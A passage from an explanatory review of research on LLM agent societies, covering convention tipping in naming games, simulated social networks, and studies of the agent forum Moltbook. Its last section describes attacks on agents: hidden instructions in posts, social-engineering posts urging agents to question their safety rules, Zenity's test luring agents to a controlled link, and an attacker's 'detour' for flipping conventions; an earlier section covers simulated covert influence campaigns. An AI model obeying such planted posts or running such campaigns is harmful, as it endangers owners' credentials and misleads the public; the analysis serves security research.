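|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
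| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations drifted from Q to M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because they come from only three runs, with larger populations and a memory of three turns. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention.

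Later work has confirmed that language models have no single tipping point. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a version of the game with 12 fairly small open-weight models. Ten formed conventions, and nine of those were tested to see whether a committed minority could overturn the convention. A minority of 20% was enough with two models, five others needed 30% or 40%, and two kept their convention even at 40%.

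The threshold also depends on which two conventions compete. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for every pair among eight words for emotions, using four other open-weight models. In populations running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%.

An attacker can exploit this asymmetry by taking a detour. A population that won't move directly from convention A to convention B may move easily from A to C, and then from C to B. The researchers found cases where the direct change required a committed majority, or was impossible, while each step of the detour required only a committed minority. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents needed across both steps. But an attacker needs only one good route, so a convention's resistance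 to a direct challenge is a poor guide to its safety.

### Populations of different models

In all these experiments, every agent in a population ran on the same model, which is unlikely on a public platform. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed three models of different strength from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, with eight agents per model. In its game, which has no points, one agent says a meaningless five-letter label and another adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it heard. At the start, each agent's memory was filled with a label specific to its model.

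In all seven model families, including GPT-5 and Gemini, the strongest model's label won most often. When two models from the same family competed, the larger one won 67% of trials with GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% with Claude and 83% with Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size from different families competed, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, so none clearly dominated.

Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with an equation. If x<sub>k</sub> is the share of the population's output that consists of label k, and w<sub>k</sub> is the "assertion strength" of the model that brought it, the share changes at the rate

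x<sub>k</sub> × (w<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub> − Σ w<sub>l</sub>x<sub>l</sub>²),

where the sum runs over all labels and one unit of time is roughly how long an agent takes to replace its whole memory. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the output, the sum comes to 1.02. The largest model's label then grows at a relative rate of 3.44/3 − 1.02, or about 13% per unit of time. The middle one grows at about 5% and the smallest shrinks at about 18%. Since w<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub> rises as a label spreads, the leader's advantage usually increases, and the largest model's label won 78% of these trials.

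The equation summarises the result more than it explains it, because the researchers fitted the strengths to the same trials. They attribute the result to larger models exaggerating whatever majority they find in their own memory. An agent that has mostly heard one label uses that label even more often than it heard it, and a few contrary messages hardly change that. If this holds outside the game, counting accounts on a mixed platform would understate the influence of agents running on stronger models, at least on matters with no right answer.

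### Camps and unequal attention

The naming game pairs agents at random and has no followers or popular posts. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a simple social network with 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a persona based on a respondent to a survey of American voters, including age, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, one random user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone.

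The network split along party lines. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, the number of links between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84, so about 92% of links stayed within a group. Attention was also concentrated, with the top 10% of users having 75% to 80% of all followers and 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower counts. Two other models produced the same general patterns.

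The researchers then tried six remedies. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in attention, from 0 if every user gets the same amount to 1 if one user gets it all.

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time, not popularity | Gini fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The camps remained, and partisan users gained a larger advantage. |
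| Favour posts with fewer reposts | The largest following fell from 203 to 132. No measurable effect on the camps or the partisan advantage. |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect on anything. |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | The E–I index moved from −0.84 to −0.74 and the partisan advantage shrank, but attention became slightly more unequal. |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Agents followed and reposted more. Little effect on the camps or inequality. |
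| Hide biographies when agents decide whom to follow | Little effect. |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform did have a crude one, which filled half of each user's feed with popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The time-ordered feed is a better test of their claim because it removes this ranking. With that feed, much of the inequality in attention disappeared but the camps remained. In this simulation, ranking by popularity therefore caused much of the inequality, while the camps came from the agents' own choices.

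The researchers describe the effects as upper limits because they made each remedy stronger than a real platform plausibly would. But the four remedies that changed the feed did not alter the half that came from followed accounts, so a more thorough redesign might have larger effects.

### Accounts with a hidden aim

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion through accounts that hide their common purpose. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated one on a network modelled on X. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, half of which shared the campaign's views. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

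The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, campaign agents knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In the second, their prompt also named their teammates. In the third, they also planned together. Every five steps, they reviewed how their posts had done and each proposed three ideas, which a separate agent merged into five strategies for the whole team. The plans resembled the tactics of real campaigns, such as repeating shared phrases and boosting posts that were already popular.

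| | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

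Density is the share of possible links between campaign agents that actually exist, clustering is how often an agent's contacts are linked to each other, and reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways. The increases in these measures are more informative than their levels, because the density and reciprocity figures can't both follow the usual definitions. Among ten accounts, a density of 0.89 would make at least 87% of links mutual.

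Naming the teammates strengthened the network about as much as joint planning did. Orlando and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that agents need only know who is on their side to coordinate. According to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the instructions.

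Agents that knew only the goal had no list of allies and no way to plan, yet they still gave 82% of their re-shares to one another, probably because they were all looking for posts that helped the campaign. Their posts were also more alike than those of ordinary agents (0.89 against 0.62), and they re-shared the same material more often (0.28 against 0.11). Accounts with the same goal can therefore look coordinated in the data even if they have never communicated.

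The effect on the audience was smaller. Ordinary agents re-shared more campaign posts when the campaign was better organised, but they commented no more often, and the campaign didn't reach a more varied audience. Agents that already shared the campaign's views took up the hashtag fastest. With only three runs per arrangement, small differences between the columns could easily be due to chance.

### The dispute over validity

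Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may have drawn on what the models had read about such games instead of working out a convention among themselves. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted correctly how the game would end.

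Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models how many opponents each agent faced, and every answer was one. An agent that acted as if this were true and rigidly repeated its first successful letter would make agreement across the population harder, since different pairs would get stuck on different letters. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 abandons Q even without committed agents. The reply is convincing on these later findings but weaker on agreement itself, because a learned rule to repeat successes would do much to produce agreement.

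Bin Tareaf's experiments support a position between the two, in which interaction matters and what the agents have in common from the start makes agreement easier. In his basic version, every agent saw the possible names in the same order, and the population agreed very quickly, apparently because the agents shared a preference for certain names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, the agents still agreed in every run with seven of the eight models, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

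A broader criticism is that researchers seldom check simulated people against real ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 papers and found that seven had no human data to compare with. Bin Tareaf did make such comparisons, and the models mostly failed. In one game, players repeatedly choose how much money to put into a common pot. Eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. People contribute less as the game goes on, whereas seven of the models contributed more. It is a serious problem for a social simulation if models stop resembling people once they interact.

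Defenders reply that researchers can calibrate simulations with real data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) modelled a technology forum on Voat, using the real forum's activity records to set how quickly users joined and left. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) showed real posts from X to 13,835 agents and tested three ways of getting them to engage with more news. All three worked, and moving news up the feed worked best. The paper compared one of them, adding news to the feed, with a similar experiment on people, and the effects were in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is better evidence than a simulation that only looks realistic, but it covers one intervention over a short period, which gave errors little time to build up.

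### When the agents are the subject

Much of this criticism matters less if the question is how AI agents behave among themselves. A simulation of voters has to show that language models act like voters, but the users of a forum such as Moltbook are language models, so it makes no difference whether people would have done the same. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they never meant their agents to represent people. Memorised behaviour is also relevant, since an agent that repeats behaviour from its training data still affects whoever reads its posts.

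These findings apply to the agents people deploy only if the simulated agents resemble them, and their personas are an obvious difference. Larooij and Törnberg assigned party loyalties to their agents, so the camps may be weak evidence about a forum where most agents have no party. The unequal attention probably carries over better, because it came largely from a feed that made popular posts more visible. Orlando and colleagues' campaign agents were also following orders, so their behaviour shows how agents run a campaign when told to, but not whether they would start one by themselves.

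Using one model for every agent is another limitation, because copies of one model may agree faster or write more alike than a mixed population would. Minegishi and colleagues found that the mix of models can determine which convention a population adopts, but nobody has yet repeated the social network or campaign simulations with mixed populations.

Small changes in how a persona is written can also alter the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Rewriting the same persona from a paragraph into a bulleted list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash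 and only 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, putting the persona in a table stopped one model from forming any conventions.

Such extreme cases are a minority. Three of Bin Tareaf's five sets of games had enough runs for significance tests. In those three, changing only the format had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changing what the agents were told had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Convention formation was the only finding that he judged robust across models and prompts.

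In a simulation of people, this sensitivity is an error, because formatting a person's biography as bullet points doesn't make them less cooperative. But deployed agents' behaviour does depend on how their instructions are worded, so a result from one prompt may not predict what agents with other prompts will do. Where thousands of agents load the same instruction file, as they do on Moltbook, a small edit to that file could change the whole population's behaviour at once.

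## Moltbook: do the agents influence one another?

Researchers can look for these effects on Moltbook among agents that people actually use. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened the forum on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. It works much like Reddit. Agents check in every half hour and can post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote. Schlicht said he wrote none of the code and directed an AI assistant to build the forum.

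By June the site counted 2.9 million registered agents, though owners had verified only about 207,000. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) collected the public record up to 31 July and found 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts. More than nine in ten registered agents had therefore never written anything, and only 45,507 had ever commented. Moltbook is still running, but posting peaked in the second week and kept falling, while comments levelled off. *Form Without Function* had counted 1.3 million posts by 9 March, or about 33,000 a day, and the July total implies about 13,500 a day after that.

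Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, grouped 106,136 English posts from the first week by topic, based on their titles. About 31% concerned consciousness and identity, 22% code and infrastructure, and 18% crypto tokens. About 70% of the posts were in a single submolt called "general".

### Who answers whom

Researchers study contact between agents by drawing a network that links each commenter to the account it answered. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days. Li, Ma and colleagues used a snapshot of 122,438 posts from 4 February, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merges ten public datasets covering the first month.

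| | Period | Accounts | Reciprocity | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 19.7% | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | to 4 February | 22,021 | 12.9% | 4 replies for every 100 comments |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | 2.9% | 65.6% of posts got no comment |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January–9 March | 120,811 | 3.3% | in 85.6% of conversations, no reply got a reply |

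The fall in reciprocity is probably smaller than it looks. In Holtz's network, 6,899 pairs of accounts commented on each other. Holtz's measure counts links, and these pairs make up 19.7% of them because each pair has two. They make up only 10.9% of the pairs with any contact. Feng and colleagues describe their figure as a rate for pairs, and if it is, it would be about 5.6% on Holtz's measure. Missing data also lowers the figure. A crawler that misses half the links at random also misses half the return links, so measured reciprocity halves. *Form Without Function* notes that Moltbook's interface returns deep threads incompletely.

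Even so, the rates are low for a social network. *Form Without Function* gives 22% to 60% for human platforms, although the lower figure is based on Twitter follows rather than replies. Di Ciocco and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the same method to Moltbook and to Reddit in the first half of 2008, just after Reddit had let users create their own communities. They counted the patterns of comments in each group of three connected users. Moltbook had far more cases of one account commenting on two others and getting no reply from either, while two-way exchanges were more common on Reddit.

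Uneven activity, such as a few hyperactive commenters, doesn't fully explain the lack of mutual contact between accounts. Hou and Ji (2026) tested this explanation in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, using data from 2 February on 17,417 accounts. They rewired the network at random while keeping each account's number of incoming and outgoing links. Groups of three accounts with mutual links were rarer in the real network than in the rewired ones.

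### Reach without conversation

If agent A comments on agent B's post, A has probably read it, and B may have influenced A. Low reciprocity doesn't rule that out, but it makes argument unlikely, since B would have to read A's objection and respond. *Form Without Function* found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. Debates lasting several rounds, as in laboratory experiments, hardly ever happen on Moltbook. Agents that read without writing leave no public trace, so these studies can't detect any influence on them.

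A few accounts write a large share of Moltbook's comments, but no account receives a large share. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers 1.84 million comments posted up to 8 February. The three busiest commenters wrote about a quarter of them, while the account that received the most comments got 4,462, or about 0.24%. Hou and Ji call attention on Moltbook extremely unequal because the top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming links. Attention was far more unequal in Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network.

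The busiest commenters can therefore reach many agents, and repetition may be enough to set the tone of a thread. They have less chance to build a reputation. Li, Li and Zhou ranked accounts each day with PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from accounts that themselves get attention. Only a handful stood out on any day, and the handful changed daily. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, and only one drew recommendations of real accounts or posts. This may mean that agents have no shared idea of who matters, but it also shows how easily a post from an unknown account goes unanswered.

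### Steady topics, unchanging agents

Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting change by turning each post into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged each day's embeddings to find the centre of that day's discussion. After the first few days this centre hardly moved, while individual posts remained very different from one another. The overall mix of topics on Moltbook had become steady, without agents all writing about the same thing.

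A steady mix is poor evidence of influence, because the daily average of tens of thousands of agents with fixed personas would be steady even if they never read what the others wrote.

Di Ciocco and colleagues found some convergence over six months. Submolts became more alike towards the end of July, and their contents matched their names less and less. Agents may have been copying one another. But most accounts stopped posting within weeks, so the ones that remained may simply have been less varied.

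Li, Li and Zhou compared the first and second halves of each agent's posting history, for agents with at least ten posts. Most agents had drifted only a little. They drifted in different directions and were as likely to move away from the forum's centre as towards it.

The researchers then tested whether agents learn from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the popular ones:

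net progress = change in distance from the least popular posts − change in distance from the most popular posts.

Suppose an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and its distance from its popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Its net progress is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08, and a positive number means the agent moved towards the kind of post that earned votes. To see what chance would give, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical and centred on zero.

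This is a well-designed test, but the votes may have given agents little to learn from. Li, Ma and colleagues counted 3.4 million upvotes and only 11,197 downvotes in the first week. If agents approve nearly everything, a post's score depends heavily on how many of them happened to see it.

Li, Li and Zhou tested the effect of reading in a similar way. When an agent commented on a post, they compared about 20 of the agent's posts from before the comment with 20 from after it, and measured whether the later ones were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. They did the same with random posts from that day that the agent hadn't commented on, and again found no visible difference between the two.

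This test could easily miss a brief effect. If an agent's next post moves 0.2 closer to what it has just read and the following 19 don't move at all, the average shifts by only 0.01. The test also needs agents that post a lot, but the average author in the data had written about seven posts. Embeddings of this kind also mostly capture subject matter, so the test could miss an agent that changed its mind about a piece of software, or installed it, but kept writing about software.

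### Rewards and norms

Feng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, adopt the norms of their communities and object when others break them.

To test whether rewards encouraged more posting, they calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. They took anything above 50% as a sign of encouragement. The share averaged about 60% among the agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval) and about 35% among those around the middle of the ranking.

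The paper's main analysis has no baseline for these figures, but a rough one is easy to work out. If an agent has n posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share that comes afterwards is

(n − 1) / 2n.

The figure expected by chance is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and always below 50%. The 35% in the middle of the ranking is about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts. The 60% at the top is higher than chance, but early posts had an advantage whatever their quality. In the first days 94.6% of posts got at least one comment, according to Holtz, while over the whole month about a third did. So even if votes had no effect on an agent, its most popular post would tend to be an early one, with most of its other posts coming later.

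Feng and colleagues also found that after their most popular post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less similar to their public self-description. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers attribute this drift to reward, but they also found that similarity declines over an agent's first week regardless of rewards. Many agents begin by introducing themselves, so their early posts naturally match their description. Token minting may also have contributed to the drop. Under a scheme called mbc-20, agents created crypto tokens by posting a line of code in a fixed format, and an agent that started doing this would appear to have suddenly abandoned its persona. These lines made up 57% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February.

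The claim that rewards work on people is also less certain than the comparison suggests. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be human or bots. The awards didn't make recipients more active, and awards from bots could make them less active when the bot said the user had won a lottery. Awards did encourage users to talk to each other directly.

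To look for norms, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts and had a language model judge whether each group followed a recognisable pattern. At least one group did in 130 of the submolts. The model's judgements on minting posts agreed almost perfectly with a simple search for the code, but those posts are easy to recognise, so the agreement doesn't show that the model can recognise subtler customs. A shared pattern also doesn't show that newcomers picked it up from the community, since agents with the same model and instructions may write alike anyway. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that Moltbook's communities were more uniform internally than Reddit's but less distinct from one another, which suggests that many of these patterns are common to the agents in general.

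The complaints are better evidence of influence. In submolts unrelated to crypto, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the minting in ordinary language, and 305 of them objected to it. One described a feed that was 90% code. Half of the communities that discussed minting without receiving any minting posts also produced a complaint. Unless their owners suggested the subject, other posts clearly affected what these agents wrote about. But there is no sign that the complaints restrained anyone, and the dataset contains nearly 600,000 minting posts.

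Hostility also clustered within threads. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Agents may have been responding to the hostility, or the subject may have provoked each of them separately.

### How far the findings conflict

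Much of the disagreement comes from the different time spans studied. Feng and colleagues' best evidence concerns what agents write while the provocation is still in their context. Li, Li and Zhou measured whether any effect lasted over the next ten or twenty posts. Both findings can be true, because an agent can complain about spam while spam fills its context and half an hour later write exactly as it did before.

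The conflict over rewards is more serious. Popular agents may post more without changing what they post, which would fit both sets of results on volume and content. But if votes caused the drift away from personas, it should appear in Li, Li and Zhou's vote test, at least as a difference between popular and unpopular posts. It doesn't, and theirs is the test with a control. For now, the evidence suggests that agents react briefly to other agents' text and gives little reason to believe that votes train them.

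### Reacting to the context

The agents' design may explain this combination. By default, agents don't save the posts they browse, so a post can shape the reply an agent is writing and then drop out of its context. Dube and colleagues call this "goldfish-horizon cognition". Apparent learning may therefore be only a reaction to the current context.

The shape of the threads fits this account. In their data, 94.7% of comments were directly under a post and only 0.08% were three or more levels down. Second-level comments were more similar to the comment just above them than to the original post, with average similarities of 0.477 and 0.288. But human conversations also drift off topic, and the researchers had no matched human data to show whether agents drift more.

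The forum as a whole could change even if the agents had no private memory. If one agent reads a phrase and uses it in a post, and a second agent reads that post and repeats the phrase, the phrase spreads even though neither agent remembers it. Dube and colleagues compare the stream of posts to an external memory that the agents share. In the naming game, a memory of five turns was enough for agents to settle on a common letter.

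The memory limit is also less strict than the goldfish comparison implies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, routine note-saving was enough to carry planted claims into agents' long-term memory. Dube and colleagues inspected only one agent's set-up, so their work can't show how often other agents save what they read.

Changes to the site's instruction files had clearer effects on agents than agents had on one another. *Form Without Function* used archived copies of the files to date six changes over 40 days. New rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once, and daily posts halved after a redesign of the recurring checklist on 1 March. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until the site made it a step in the checklist, which qualifies Dube and colleagues' view that such advice shapes everything agents write. The cause of a surge in posts on 11 and 12 February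 is less clear. *Form Without Function* attributes it to an instruction change, but the minting craze had peaked only two days earlier.

### Replaying the training data

Many sceptics think the agents influence one another even less. Willison said that the agents were playing out science fiction from their training data, and others have suggested that they reproduce the habits of social media, which also makes up much of that data. On this view, an agent would write about its fear of being switched off even if the forum were empty.

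Some of what the agents post resembles what people had already written. Nearly a third of early posts were about consciousness and identity, a favourite theme of stories about AI. Holtz found identity words in 68.1% of distinct messages, but that figure is surely too high because the list of keywords included "think", "feel" and "being". The phrase "my human" appeared about 94 times per 1,000 messages. People have long used the same phrase when writing in the voice of their cats and dogs, though Holtz regards it as a custom of the forum with no parallel in human social media.

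Other findings don't fit the idea that the agents simply replay their training data. Agents that copied Reddit closely would quarrel, downvote and answer back. But on Moltbook, only 0.016% of comments received a downvote, and *Form Without Function* reports that explicit disagreement made up 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts. Training data may supply the themes and phrasing, while instructions, the models' trained politeness and the half-hourly timer determine how agents behave towards each other.

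Training data also can't explain references to things that didn't exist when the models were trained. The mbc-20 scheme began on Moltbook, so the agents that complained about it must have learned of it from the forum, their owners or some other current source. Training data can't explain why the number of posts halved right after a change to the checklist, either. Repeated wording is weaker evidence of influence. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16.1% of the total, but several of these templates were advertisements for tokens. One operator with a script could have produced thousands of them without any agent copying another.

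### Tests that could separate the explanations

Public posts alone probably can't settle whether the agents influence one another. As *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out, they don't show how much owners steer their agents. They also don't show what was in an agent's context or which model wrote the post.

An experiment could get around this by controlling what agents read. Researchers could invent a word for some harmless thing, show posts containing it to a random half of a group of agents with known models and instructions, and show the other half the same posts with an ordinary word instead. The agents could not have learned the invented word in training, and chance alone would determine which of them saw it. If the first group never uses the word, the posts did not influence their vocabulary. If agents use it only while the posts are in their context, they are responding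 to their current input. If they still use it days later, when the posts are no longer in their context, the influence has lasted, and their memory files should show how.

The same design would also test influence on opinions and actions, which matter more than vocabulary. For example, an agent in a closed copy of the forum could read a recommendation for a harmless program and later choose between that program and an equivalent one. Identical agents with an empty feed would show what the model and persona produce alone. Dube and colleagues propose related tests, such as giving agents a memory that stores the feed automatically, or shortening their persona files to see whether they write less about themselves.

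The effect of votes also needs a randomised test. *Form Without Function* cites an experiment on a human platform in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Researchers could give randomly chosen posts on an agent forum an extra upvote to test whether it attracts more, then follow the agents that wrote them to test whether it changes what they write.

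## Moltbook: planted instructions, scams and hidden humans

An agent that obeys a malicious post even once may install a harmful program or give away a password. People tried this on Moltbook. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* reported that some of the crypto trading tools on the site contained viruses aimed at users' wallets. Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook* quotes the researcher, who posed as an agent. Other accounts asked for the researcher's crypto wallet and suggested commands to run.

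### Counting attacks

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks in 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents wrote in the site's first nine days. Their detector looked for wording typical of seven categories of attack and found 15,915 instances. "API injection" made up 61.5% of them, social engineering 31.9% and prompt injection 3.7%. An API is the interface through which programs send commands to a site. The paper's list of examples includes none of API injection. Social engineering normally means manipulating someone into acting against their own interests, but the main example here is a post called "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", which urged agents to question their safety rules.

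The paper's categories are loose. Its example of prompt injection is a post that reported a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included working code to exploit it. The post was dangerous to publish, but it isn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Keyword matching also can't distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes one, and the researchers acknowledge that their counts may be too high or too low.

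They conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but the percentages only show how often each kind of attack appeared, not how often it succeeded.

### Why engagement isn't obedience

The paper's other evidence is that attack posts had an average score of 309.3, about six times that of other posts (51.3), and drew about twice as many comments (8.0 against 3.8).

A few enormous scores may account for the whole sixfold gap. The averages in the paper imply that the detector flagged about 5,630 posts. Two posts that the researchers list as social engineering scored about 730,700 each. If the detector flagged both, the average score of the remaining attack posts was

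(5,630 × 309.3 − 2 × 730,700) / 5,628 ≈ 50,

which is no higher than for ordinary posts. The paper lists two more posts with huge scores as attacks, but the detector can't have flagged all four, because their scores add up to more than the total for all flagged posts.

The scores are hard to believe. A score of 730,700 is about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Silent accounts may have voted, but the flaw in the voting system also let one account vote many times. *The Lobster Tank*, an analysis of 199,879 Moltbook posts from the first 23 days, found an account called agent_smith with 235,871 karma, although its posts had received only 53 upvotes. The account was one of 39 with nearly the same name.

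Comment counts are also a poor measure of influence. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that some posts stayed at the top of the "hot" list for more than 17 days. Agents fetched the same posts at every check and could comment each time, and some posts collected tens of thousands of comments this way. Many comments had little to do with the post. BGR quotes one reply to "Awakening Code", "The unaccountable licorice harasses play". Under a post about nuclear war, an agent wrote 462 words explaining why it couldn't play the character.

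Zhang, Mei and colleagues also sorted the replies to attacks. About 17% discussed the attack as philosophy, 7.5% warned about it or reported it, and 4.9% complied. "Complied" describes only the text of a comment. An agent can agree with a post and do nothing, or follow its instructions without commenting.

*The Lobster Tank* describes an account that published 1,883 posts containing a hidden instruction for agents to upvote them. The posts averaged 0.2 upvotes, compared with 3.8 across the site. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the posts were near-copies of one greeting and would have earned few votes anyway. But if even one agent had obeyed each post, the average would have been at least 1.

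### Zenity's field test

Zenity, a security company, measured obedience more directly by publishing Moltbook posts that contained a harmless link and recording visits to the linked page.

Zenity's researchers first tested drafts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and two Claude models. These agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and skipped anything that looked like spam. They were more likely to respond to posts that read like ordinary contributions on subjects they already dealt with. The researchers then published many variations from several accounts, which also upvoted the posts. One post had 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's accounts.

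In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so the number of addresses only roughly indicates how many agents visited. An agent whose address changes is counted more than once, and agents sharing a network are counted as one. Some visitors may also have been people or search eng
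ine crawlers, since anyone can read Moltbook. In its own conclusion, Zenity refers only to "hundreds" of agents.

Nobody knows how many agents saw the posts, so the test's success rate is unknown. Opening a link is also fairly innocent, and an agent that opens one might still refuse to send a password or install a program. Even so, Zenity Labs showed that a stranger could get many agents to load a page the stranger controlled, where a real attacker could have put further instructions.

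Crude commands did badly in Zenity's results, as they did in the failed appeal for upvotes. Zenity's results also give some support to Zhang and colleagues' view that persuasive posts are more dangerous than technical tricks, and they are better evidence for it than scores and comments.

### Warnings and token promotion

Agents sometimes warned one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", and 18.4% of posts did. Replies to these posts were more often cautionary than replies to other posts.

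Such a broad word list catches harmless advice along with dangerous instructions. Manik and Wang also used a word list to identify cautionary replies, and it included "unsafe" and "risky", which would appear in almost any discussion of security. They could not check whether any agent carried out an instruction, or decided against it after reading a warning.

One warning reached a wide audience. According to *The Lobster Tank*, the agent eudaemon_0 reported a real program that stole login details, and 1,340 posts mentioned that agent by name. Someone also apparently used the voting flaw to inflate karma on a large scale, and the code published in the report on that flaw would have made this easier.

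Token promoters relied on volume. Zhang and colleagues found the same line for creating a token called CLAW posted 2,411 times under 136 names, with an average score of 1.3. Posts containing crypto terms scored 34 on average, compared with 96 for other posts. The researchers interpret the lower scores as a sign of some community resistance. That is possible, but their search terms included "molt", which is part of the site's name, and a few posts with very high scores could explain much of the difference.

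### Who is writing?

Observers can misjudge what agents will do to each other if some of the "agents" are people. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reported the best-known figures on this. Wiz found Moltbook's database open to the public at the end of January. It listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents one person could register, and it didn't check whether a poster was an AI.

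The ratio applies to registrations, and most registered agents never posted. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) counted 55,932 agents that posted in the first two weeks and identified 18,651 owner accounts on X. If the two figures cover the same agents, that is about three agents per owner account. But nearly 31% of those accounts had no followers, so some may have been throwaway accounts belonging to the same people.

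Wiz found that the open database also let outsiders take over any agent and edit any post until Moltbook closed the last gap on 1 February. Someone other than the named account's owner or agent may therefore have written or edited a post from the first days.

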